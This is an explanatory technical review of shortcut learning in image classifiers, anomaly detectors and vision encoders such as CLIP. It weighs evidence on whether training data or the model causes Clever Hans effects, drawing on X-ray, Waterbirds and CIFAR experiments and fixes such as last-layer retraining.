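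This is strong evidence that the data is a cause, since only the data changed. The hospital was also an informative shortcut, because an X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain. It was informative partly because the labelling standards differed. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used.

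### COVID-19 and worst-case confounding

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays from COVID-19 patients were still scarce, so developers took them from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee called this near worst-case confounding because any systematic difference between the sources is also a difference between the labels. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that this confounding lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

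DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a training set from 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from NIH, then left out those taken from the side or with the patient lying down. They also built a second, better matched set in which both kinds of X-ray came from the Valencia region of Spain. A DenseNet-121 trained on the first set did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Performance also dropped greatly when the model was trained on the Spanish set and tested on the first. Matching the region was not enough to prevent this, perhaps because the Spanish X-rays still came from different hospitals and years.

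The drop might also have occurred because the second task was harder, since the Spanish labels relied on laboratory tests and some patients who test positive have lungs that look normal. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. They also tried an older, simpler network and a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, but neither did better. This is modest evidence against blaming one architecture, but all three models used standard training, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rest of the learner.

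DeGrave and colleagues made their attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients instead of LRP. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking left and right, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the letters, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the X-ray with COVID-19 and rose by 13.85 for the other. If these are natural logarithms, the swap divided the odds by about 280 for the first X-ray and multiplied them by about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so damage to the picture doesn't fully explain the result. This test on one pair of X-rays shows that the letters can strongly affect the classifier's output, but it doesn't show how often they determine it.

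DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. For instance, a network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at different hospitals, so if more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that uses sex will appear to generalise. Zech and colleagues gave a similar example. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube, which works at any hospital but does not help with patients who have not yet been treated.

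It is unclear whether these models affected anyone's care. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because most doctors relied on laboratory tests.

A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined the datasets themselves. It used networks called detectives, each of which responds to one possible cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The audit found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that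 careful collection helps, though the three collections may still contain shortcuts that the detectives could not detect.

### Traces of the camera

More recent work has studied cues that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts*, from August 2026, examines vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. Earlier research had found that encoders pick up the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels, and that these traces can affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar.

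One possible source of this sensitivity is that people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, the researchers measured the association between labels and the settings of JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was only 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but the two versions differ in many other ways.

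The researchers therefore created the association themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its pictures that received that setting, giving the rest a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. When all the settings were random, a simple classifier using the network's features identified the compression little better than chance. As the association grew stronger, the features revealed more about the compression, and compression interfered more with recognising the object. The features also revealed more about the make of camera, even though the researchers had not linked cameras to classes.

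The early layers detected traces of compression whether or not the researchers had strengthened the association. The deeper layers gradually lost this information in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept it when the association was strong. So the architecture made the traces easy to pick up, and the data affected whether the network went on using them. Augmentation that randomly blurred pictures, shifted their colours and turned some grey during training also considerably reduced sensitivity to the traces, even with the ordinary ImageNet associations left in place.

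### Limits of an audit

A successful audit shows that a model uses a cue. If the cue also correlates with the label in the training set, the training data made that cue available. To learn what would have removed the effect, researchers need a second model for comparison. Zech and colleagues and the camera researchers got one by retraining the same network on altered data. The comparison of the Fisher-vector classifier with the deep network changed both the data and the learner, so it cannot separate their effects. An audit also cannot show that a better learner would have ignored the cue. This matters most for the hospital and COVID-19 models, where the shortcut carried information that the lungs did not.

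Attribution maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not which property of those pixels matters. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher-vector classifier recognised sheep by the texture of the wool and made little use of their shape. Its maps still put most of the relevance on the sheep, so a check for reliance on the background would have missed this. Traces of compression are even harder to find with these maps because they are spread across the whole picture, with no single region to highlight.

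The choice of explanation method also affects the result. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for their two classifiers, and the rule for the Fisher-vector classifier spread relevance evenly over each patch, which made its maps coarser. This hardly matters for the finding about the tag, which cutting and pasting confirmed, but it matters more for claims that rest on the maps alone, such as how much each classifier relied on context in general.

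Maps can help where simpler checks mislead. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but according to the maps, only the Fisher-vector classifier used the hurdles. The network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump, which appear in the same pictures.

Sorting the maps automatically works best for cues like the copyright tag, which is small and nearly always in the same place. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training pictures by label and shortcut, a step that several repair methods require. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few pictures broke the correlation.

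## Audits of models trained without labels

The main argument that the model causes the Clever Hans effect comes from anomaly detection. A factory may have many photographs of undamaged bottles but few of damaged ones, so it trains a detector on the undamaged ones alone. The detector scores how unusual each new photograph is, and the factory rejects any bottle that scores above a threshold. Because every training photograph shows an undamaged bottle, no cue can correlate with a label as the copyright tag did with "horse". The Clever Hans effect occurs if the detector gives a damaged bottle a high score because of something other than the damage.

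In 2020 Kauffmann and colleagues audited three types of anomaly detector on two image collections. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits altered in fifteen ways, such as by blurring or adding a dotted line. MVTec contains photographs of fifteen products and materials, with annotations marking the defective pixels. The researchers could therefore check their attribution maps, made with a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, against the pixels that were actually abnormal.

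### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation scores a picture by its distance from the training pictures. The squared distance ‖x − x_j‖² between a new picture x and training picture x_j is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. With N training pictures, the score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²)

The setting γ controls how much the nearest training pictures count. If γ is large, the score depends almost entirely on the nearest one. This seems sensible, since an undamaged bottle should closely resemble at least one other undamaged bottle.

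The idea breaks down for pictures with many pixels, because the distances between them tend to become nearly equal. Kauffmann and colleagues derive what then happens to the score:

1. Write d_j for the squared distance to training picture j, and d̄ for the average of these distances. Taking the average out of the sum gives o(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ(d_j − d̄)).
2. If the distances are nearly equal, each exponent is close to zero, where exp(−t) is approximately 1 − t. The sum becomes N − γ Σ_j (d_j − d̄). Deviations from an average add up to zero, so only N remains, and o(x) ≈ d̄ − (log N)/γ.
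3. Let μ be the average training picture. Then d̄ = ‖x − μ‖² + (1/N) Σ_j ‖x_j − μ‖², and only the first term depends on the new picture.

The score is therefore roughly ‖x − μ‖² plus a constant, so every pixel that differs from the average picture raises it. Averaging many wooden boards blurs out their grain, so the grain of any single board differs from the average almost everywhere. If 1,000 pixels of grain each differ by 0.1 and five pixels of a small hole each differ by 1, the grain adds 10 to the score and the hole adds 5. The maps fit this account, since most of the relevance fell on the stripes for a board with small holes, and much of it fell on the digit for a digit with a dotted line.

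The second step requires γ(d_j − d̄) to be small. It isn't enough for the distances to differ little relative to their average, because with a large enough γ the nearest pictures would still dominate. The researchers chose γ by how well the detector fitted held-out normal pictures, so the derivation describes a tendency that may be stronger in some collections than in others.

More photographs of wood would give a better estimate of the average board, but the grain of each new board would still differ from that average. This supports the claim that the fault persists however much data the detector has. The kind of data still matters, because the grain would add nothing to the score if it were the same on every board.

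### Autoencoders and deep one-class models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list. The ones in this audit used 64 numbers for the digits and 512 for the MVTec photographs. Training on normal pictures reduces the difference between a picture x and its reconstruction r(x), and the anomaly score is whatever difference remains:

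o(x) = ‖r(x) − x‖²

The method assumes that the network will rebuild normal parts well and abnormal parts badly. But a short list has little room for fine detail, so the network may rebuild normal fine detail badly and a large defect fairly well. One photograph showed a bottle from above with a large contamination in the centre, but the map highlighted fine details near the outer edge. In another test, the white inside of a digit was turned black, leaving only its outline. The map highlighted the outline and missed the change inside.

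The deep one-class model uses a network to turn a picture into a list of features φ(x), rescaled so that normal pictures lie near zero, and scores the picture by its squared distance from zero, ‖φ(x)‖². The network's weights and pooling (which merges neighbouring values) enlarge some differences between pictures and shrink others. This helps a classifier ignore variation unrelated to the label, but it can also shrink the difference that a defect makes. For a zipper with an abnormal opening, the map highlighted the edge of the fabric against the white background much more than the opening.

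This detector depended on labels indirectly. It took its features for the digits from a network trained to classify letters, and its features for the photographs from VGG-16, a standard pretrained classifier. The researchers also tuned the rescaling on a validation set that included some anomalies. Part of the detector's bias may therefore come from labelled data. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that human supervision enters supposedly unsupervised vision models through their data and objectives.

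### The Clever Hans score

To find the worst cases, Kauffmann and colleagues defined a score:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC as a percentage. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the true map of abnormal pixels. It is 100 if the two maps are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. The table gives the highest Clever Hans score for each detector on each collection, with the explanation accuracy calculated by subtraction.

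| Detector | Pictures | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Digits with a dotted line | 68.5 | 36.6 | 31.9 |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Sheared digits | 69.6 | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Autoencoder | Bottles | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Digits with a stripe | 100.0 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrushes | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

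The detectors had trouble with different classes, as one would expect if each has its own structural weakness. But the Clever Hans score is a poor measure of the effect, which requires right answers. A detector that guesses has a detection accuracy of 50, so if its map is useless, its Clever Hans score is about 50. Kernel density estimation detected faulty zippers with an accuracy of only 61.4, yet its Clever Hans score for zippers was 53.7, its third highest on MVTec. That score mostly reflects a failure to detect the fault.

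The score also penalises a detector for using only part of a defect. A detector that ranked every picture correctly by responding to a single pixel in a 100-pixel defect would have a cosine similarity of 1/√100, or 0.1. Its Clever Hans score would therefore be 90, even though that pixel is part of the defect.

Another problem is that the maps explain the size of a score, while detection depends on the difference between scores. The grain raises the scores of sound boards too. If it raises every board's score by a similar amount, damaged boards score higher than sound ones because of their holes. The detector could then be right for the right reason even though its map shows mostly grain.

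The choice of map also matters. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), the detector's output is itself a coarse map, which a fixed blur enlarges to the size of the photograph. Widening the blur raised the map's average AUC for separating defective from defect-free pixels on MVTec from 0.857 to 0.922. These figures don't convert into Clever Hans scores, but they show that processing after detection can considerably change an explanation's accuracy.

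Liznerski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 audit, found that a one-class model had learned a shortcut that clearly came from the data. They treated PASCAL VOC horse pictures as anomalies and ImageNet pictures as normal. The map highlighted the copyright tag on some horse pictures and bars and fences on others. They suggested cleaning or extending the training data. They had trained this detector on labelled anomalies, so it was close to an ordinary two-class classifier, and the result is weak evidence about detectors trained only on normal pictures.

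Kauffmann and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by putting their three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaging them. On MVTec, the combination detected defects slightly less well than the deep one-class model but had a lower Clever Hans score. Since the data stayed the same, this is some evidence that the model matters. However, a combined map covers more kinds of feature, so it is more likely to overlap with the defect. This overlap can lower the Clever Hans score even if the detector also still relies on the wrong pixels.

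### The detector that failed on smoother pictures

The follow-up, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), tested detectors on changed pictures, which is stronger evidence than a map. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint (Kauffmann and colleagues).

The researchers built a detector called D2Neighbors, which is closely related to kernel density estimation and scores a photograph by its distance from similar training photographs. They kept the five MVTec categories on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They first shrank the photographs with a fast method that copies single pixels and leaves a grainy texture. They then switched, as a factory might after a software update, to a better method that smooths the photographs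 while shrinking them.

The F1 score measures a detector's performance by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of defects it catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. The F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The grain had been adding to the distance between any two photographs. Without it, every photograph had a lower anomaly score, and many defective products fell below the threshold.

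| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The second detector adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives more weight to small differences spread over the whole picture. It did worse, as expected from the explanation. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares small patches of a picture by their features, also lost accuracy. The remedy was to blur every picture before it reached the detector, in both training and testing.

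This is good evidence that the grain affected the detectors' decisions, but weaker evidence that the detectors could no longer distinguish damaged products from sound ones, because F1 depends on the threshold. If the scores for all products fell by a similar amount, lowering the threshold would have recovered much of the lost F1.

The experiment also doesn't show that the cause lies in the detector alone, because the first resizing method had added the grain to the training pictures. The blur could be described as a new first layer of the model or as a cleaner set of pictures, and the results would be the same.

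### Text on X-rays

The follow-up also audited vision encoders. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, using an objective that makes a picture's features match those of its own caption. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions.

Kauffmann and colleagues examined which parts of two pictures make an encoder treat them as similar. They measured similarity by the dot product of the pictures' features, Σ_k Φ_k(x)Φ_k(x′), where Φ_k(x) is feature k of picture x. They then used a method called BiLRP to divide this number among pairs of regions, one from each picture. When the encoder was PubMedCLIP and the pictures were COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both.

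They then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's features to detect COVID-19. Like DeGrave and colleagues, they combined sources that differed in how common the disease was. All 2,597 X-rays from the NIH were negative, while a collection hosted on GitHub had 342 positive and 193 negative ones. Accuracy averaged over the two labels was 88.6% on the whole test set but 75.2% on the GitHub part. In the test set, the classifier got every NIH X-ray right but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40%) as positive.

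*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by the researchers' own institute, BIFOLD, traces the reliance on text to CLIP and calls such encoders "a single point of failure". That may well be right, since PubMedCLIP started from CLIP's parameters. But the classifier learned from labels, and the annotations on an X-ray helped to identify its source, which predicted the label much as the hospital did in the study by Zech and colleagues. This case shows that PubMedCLIP made the text available to the classifier, but the researchers tested no other encoder on the X-rays, so we can't tell whether another would have done better.

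### Trucks and fish

A more informative comparison used four encoders with the same ResNet-50 architecture: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised baseline trained on ImageNet with its labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from pictures alone. Both make two altered copies of each picture by random cropping and recolouring, and train the network to give the copies similar features. To stop all pictures from getting the same features, SimCLR also pushes the features of different pictures apart, while Barlow Twins uses another method.

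The researchers trained one linear classifier on each encoder's features to separate eight ImageNet classes of truck, and another to separate sixteen classes of fish. Some pictures of garbage trucks have a logo in the lower left corner, so the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures of trucks. People appear more often with some fish than with others, so the researchers also tested on pictures with people in them, reweighted to weaken the link between people and particular fish.

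| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The result for CLIP and the logo is convincing. Only the logo changed, and the classifier on CLIP's features got 18 fewer pictures right. Of its errors, 55.1% were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. (The supplement's text gives slightly different truck accuracies, such as 86.6% for CLIP, but ranks the encoders in the same order.)

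The researchers then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Removing five raised accuracy on pictures with the logo to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures at 85.2%. Removing twenty lowered both to 81.2%. This confirms that the text features caused the errors, though it doesn't explain why CLIP learned those features.

The results for fish are less clear. Accuracy on an ordinary mixture of pictures with and without people must lie between the accuracies on the two parts, but all four encoders did worse on both parts than on the whole. The reweighting must therefore explain some of the drop. SimCLR did about equally well with and without people, so its fall from 82.2% to 78.6% is weak evidence that people misled it. Barlow Twins did 5.5 points worse with people than without, while the baseline did 2.3 points better. The mistakes give some support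 to the idea that people misled SimCLR. In pictures with people, more than 70% of the wrong answers from SimCLR and Barlow Twins were one of the six fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the baseline.

### Objective, pictures and labels

The four encoders share an architecture, so the architecture cannot explain why they differ. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences to training. They suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins favour people because a person in the middle of a photograph remains visible after random cropping and is enough to match the two cropped copies, and that CLIP favours text and faces because these help to match a picture with its caption.

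CLIP is a poor test of the training objective's effect because it learned from different images than the baseline did. SimCLR and Barlow Twins would be better tests if they had been trained on the same images as the baseline, but the researchers took pretrained parameters for both from a public library and do not state which images they were trained on. Even with identical images, the baseline would have had an advantage, because its ImageNet labels included the trucks and fish in the test. Training on those labels encouraged it to represent fish, and SimCLR had no such labels. One could call this a difference in objective or in data.

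All of these tests also end with a classifier trained on labels. The encoder affects how available the logo is to that classifier, and the labelled pictures make the logo predictive of "garbage truck". Without that link, using the logo would have done little to help the classifier fit the labels.

The preprint concludes that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning come less from the data, and more from inductive biases, than those in supervised learning. For supervised learning, it relies mainly on earlier audits, such as that of Lapuschkin and colleagues, which did not separate the effect of the data from that of the learner. Its own supervised baseline fits this contrast poorly, because the network hardly used the link between logo and garbage truck even though the link was in the labelled pictures. According to a footnote, earlier work had found supervised models relying on logos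 for the same class. If some supervised networks rely on the logo and others don't, then the learner matters in supervised learning too.

### Later evidence on encoders

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply or repeated the detector experiments, but other studies test parts of the claim. The most direct evidence about CLIP and text comes from a paper that predates the follow-up, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023). It examined LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web pictures with captions. About 55% of the pictures contain text, and about 15% of the words in captions also appear in the picture, or 30% if near matches count. When a picture contains words from its caption, a network can match the two by reading those words.

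CLIP models trained under the same settings on different selections from LAION-2B differed in how well they matched a printed word to the same word in a caption. Models trained only on pictures with text did best. A model trained on 100 million pictures without detected text scored 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The smaller training set does not seem to explain the difference, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pictures scored 0.268. The training objective stayed the same across the new models, so the data is a cause of CLIP's reliance on text. The objective may also be a cause, since it rewards any match between picture and caption.

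LAION-2B also shows how a model's bias can become part of the data. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP's average matching score fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when they removed the text from pictures, but only to 0.326 when they removed random areas of similar shape. The filter was therefore more likely to keep pictures with text, and later models learned from the pictures it kept.

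*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-type models. One of its tests was UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a classifier about the type of car. Worst-group accuracy barely correlated with the number of parameters (0.05) but correlated moderately with the amount of training data (0.41). In seven groups of models that differed only in training data, models trained on larger and more carefully selected datasets also tended to do better. All these models learn by matching images with text, so the comparison is more informative about data versus model size than about data versus training objective.

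*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) supports the follow-up's explanation in terms of training objectives. It examines contrastive learning, the family that includes SimCLR and CLIP, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Changing how hard the pairs were to tell apart changed which features the network learned, though improving one feature often made another worse.

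In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) concluded that what a model trains on affects its reliance on spurious cues far more than how it trains. They compared 89 models on 357 ImageNet classes, measuring how much accuracy fell between pictures with strong spurious cues, such as water around an otter, and pictures without them. The variance of this drop was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models, and models tended to have trouble with the same classes (average correlation 0.69). But all the models except the CLIP models had trained on ImageNet, so the study did not compare the same learner trained on different data. The shared weaknesses could come from the pictures, from a bias common to all the networks, or from both.

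## Experiments that change the data and keep the learner

Researchers can find out what the data contribute by training the same learner on different pictures. Zech and colleagues did this with X-rays by varying the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. Bird photographs allow finer control, because researchers can paste any bird onto any background.

### Stronger correlations

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, on sets of 1,200 Waterbirds pictures. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time in every set, and the sets differed only in how well the background predicted the label. They tested each network on congruent pictures, in which bird and background indicate the same label, and on incongruent ones, in which they conflict.

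As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on congruent pictures and fell sharply on incongruent ones. The accuracy of a Bayes-optimal classifier changed far less, because the bird is the more reliable cue as long as the background is right less than 99% of the time. The network therefore relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. The results were similar on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut, but they are harder to interpret because a smile may have influenced the people who judged attractiveness.

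The optimal classifier has an advantage over the network because it is given the kind of bird and the background in each picture. The network started from random parameters and had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 pictures. Suppose it could identify the kind of bird only 85% of the time, while the background predicted the correct label 95% of the time. When the two disagreed, the odds would be about three to one in favour of the background. A shortcut that is redundant in the full distribution can therefore be informative to a learner that is still poor at recognising the core feature.

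Hermann and colleagues also changed how the pictures looked while keeping both predictivities the same. They enlarged the bird, cut out parts of the background, turned it grey, removed its fine detail or added noise to it. These changes made the networks rely more on the bird. They found the same effect, weakened by pretraining, when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet. The changes did not alter how often each label appeared with each background, so the strength of the correlation is not the only property of the data that matters.

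### Counterexamples

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, and on cut-out birds on plain grey. They tested each network on birds with scenery and on birds on grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, with scenery | Worst-group accuracy, on grey |
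|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Worst-group accuracy with scenery fell by more than 53 points between the first row and the third, and only the pictures had changed. The 73.8% calls for some caution, because a low worst-group accuracy does not have to come from a correlation in the training set. The network in the last row trained on grey backgrounds and could not have learned a link between scenery and label from those pictures, yet it did hardly better. Unfamiliar scenery may have lowered its accuracy, or it may have kept some associations from ImageNet.

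Raising the correlation both makes the background more reliable and reduces the number of counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. Discarding pictures at random also reduces the number of counterexamples, but leaves the correlation roughly unchanged. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, did this with Waterbirds, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. So the number of counterexamples seems to matter as well as their share, although the smaller subsets also contained fewer birds of every kind.

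### A patch on the dogs

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, built a shortcut with no counterexamples in the training data. They took three classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog pictures but none of the ship or automobile pictures. They trained the same small convolutional network from scratch at 17 settings, from no dogs with the square to all of them, then tested it on ships with the square and dogs without it.

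The network soon began to classify patched ships as dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. This difference makes sense because every training picture with the patch showed a dog, however few dogs had it, while a missing patch was only weak evidence against a dog until patched dogs were very common. If the three classes are equally common and 95% of dogs have the patch, only about 2% of the pictures without a patch show a dog.

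Patched ships never occur in the training data, so the data cannot determine how to classify them. A network could fit every training picture by using the patch when there is one and the object otherwise, or by always using the object. The patched dogs made it possible to learn the first rule, but the learner's inductive bias must explain why the network moved towards it.

For a sample of patched ships, Bacha and George also identified the training pictures that did most to push the network towards the wrong answer, and measured how much of that influence came from pixels inside the patch. The share grew as they patched more dogs. This links the errors to a particular part of the training data, although the method uses the trained network's gradients to estimate influence, rather than retraining the network without those pixels.

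### When the cue becomes reliable

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varied both the strength of a cue and its timing. The researchers assigned a faint texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, laid one texture over each picture, and varied how often it matched the picture's class. At 10%, the rate expected by chance, the texture carried no information about the class.

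They trained two kinds of model. One was a linear classifier on fixed features, either raw pixels or the output of a pretrained encoder. The other was a network trained from scratch on the textured pictures. For cases where the object and texture conflicted, the table shows how often each model's predictions matched the object and how often they matched the texture.

| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: object | Fixed features: texture | Whole network: object | Whole network: texture |
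|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Both kinds of model relied more on the texture as it became more predictive, but at different rates. When a quarter of the pictures still broke the correlation, the classifiers on fixed features mostly followed the object, while the whole networks mostly followed the texture. The correlation was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The whole networks were also poor at recognising objects, getting only 30.5% right even when the texture was useless, so a reliable texture would have helped them more.

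The researchers then kept training the whole networks, now on pictures in which the texture was a strong cue. Starting with pictures in which the texture was useless had delayed the shortcut but gave no lasting protection. After one pass through the new pictures, the networks that had started this way followed the texture in 82.7% of conflicts and the object in only 4.7%. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture every time.

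Lower image quality did not reduce reliance on the texture either. Networks that began with degraded pictures in which the texture always matched the object followed the texture in 98.1% of conflicts, even before the second phase. Making the texture fainter did reduce reliance on it in the classifiers on fixed features. When the texture always matched the object in training, these classifiers followed the object in 28.2% of conflicts with the faintest overlay and 7.8% with the strongest. The textures are artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to natural cues.

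### Choosing which pictures to keep

People sometimes train on a selected part of a large dataset to save computing time. Dharmasiri and colleagues examined what this does to spurious correlations on ten benchmarks, eight of them made of images. They measured the correlation in each subset by its bias level, the largest value of

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a)

over all labels y and shortcut values a. A value of 1 for every pair means that there is no link. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each are on the matching background, the bias level is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

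One common way to select pictures is by difficulty. A network trains on the whole dataset, and each picture is then scored by how far the network's output is from the right answer. A network that relies on the background tends to do badly on counterexamples, so the difficult pictures include many of them. Keeping the difficult pictures therefore usually lowers the bias level without labeling the backgrounds.

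When the model was trained on 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 30.2% with the easiest pictures, 58.2% with a random selection and 74.6% with the hardest. It was 83.3% when the researchers used group labels to make the four groups as equal as possible. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 79.0% for the easiest pictures, 58.9% for a random selection and 38.3% for the hardest.

Very small subsets of difficult pictures also failed, even though they had the lowest bias levels. To see why, Dharmasiri and colleagues made subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with the same number of pictures from each group, and varied how they chose the pictures within each group. Choosing the most difficult pictures gave worse results than choosing at random. Difficult pictures are often mislabelled or very unusual, so a model may learn little from them about what most waterbirds look like. Weakening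 the correlation is therefore not enough if the remaining pictures are poor examples of the core feature.

### Retraining the last layer

One simple fix is to discard pictures until all four groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 pictures. According to figures collected by Kirichenko and colleagues, standard training on a balanced subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 74.9% on the full set. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably explains why so few pictures were enough.

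Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a repair that uses all the training pictures. They called it deep feature reweighting, and it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the confounded data. Nobody needs to know which pictures are counterexamples.
2. Remove the last layer. The rest of the network turns a picture x into a list of features e(x), and the last layer only computed a weighted sum of them, w·e(x) + b.
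3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, and balance them by keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these pictures by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the weights.

A small example shows why this can work. Let one feature, s, be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let another, z, be +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes s + 2z, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. A new last layer that computes 2s + 0.5z from the same features gives the picture a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which correctly classifies it as a waterbird. Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that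 a picture's score on Waterbirds was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It also lowered average accuracy, weighted to match the training proportions, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The average error rate on Waterbirds roughly tripled.

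That drop in accuracy is evidence about why the network used the background. If the features had identified the bird perfectly, giving up the background would not have lowered accuracy. Some of the drop may come from fitting the new layer to fewer pictures. But the rest suggests that the background helped this network on ordinary pictures, even if, as Puli and colleagues argue, the bird's body determines every label.

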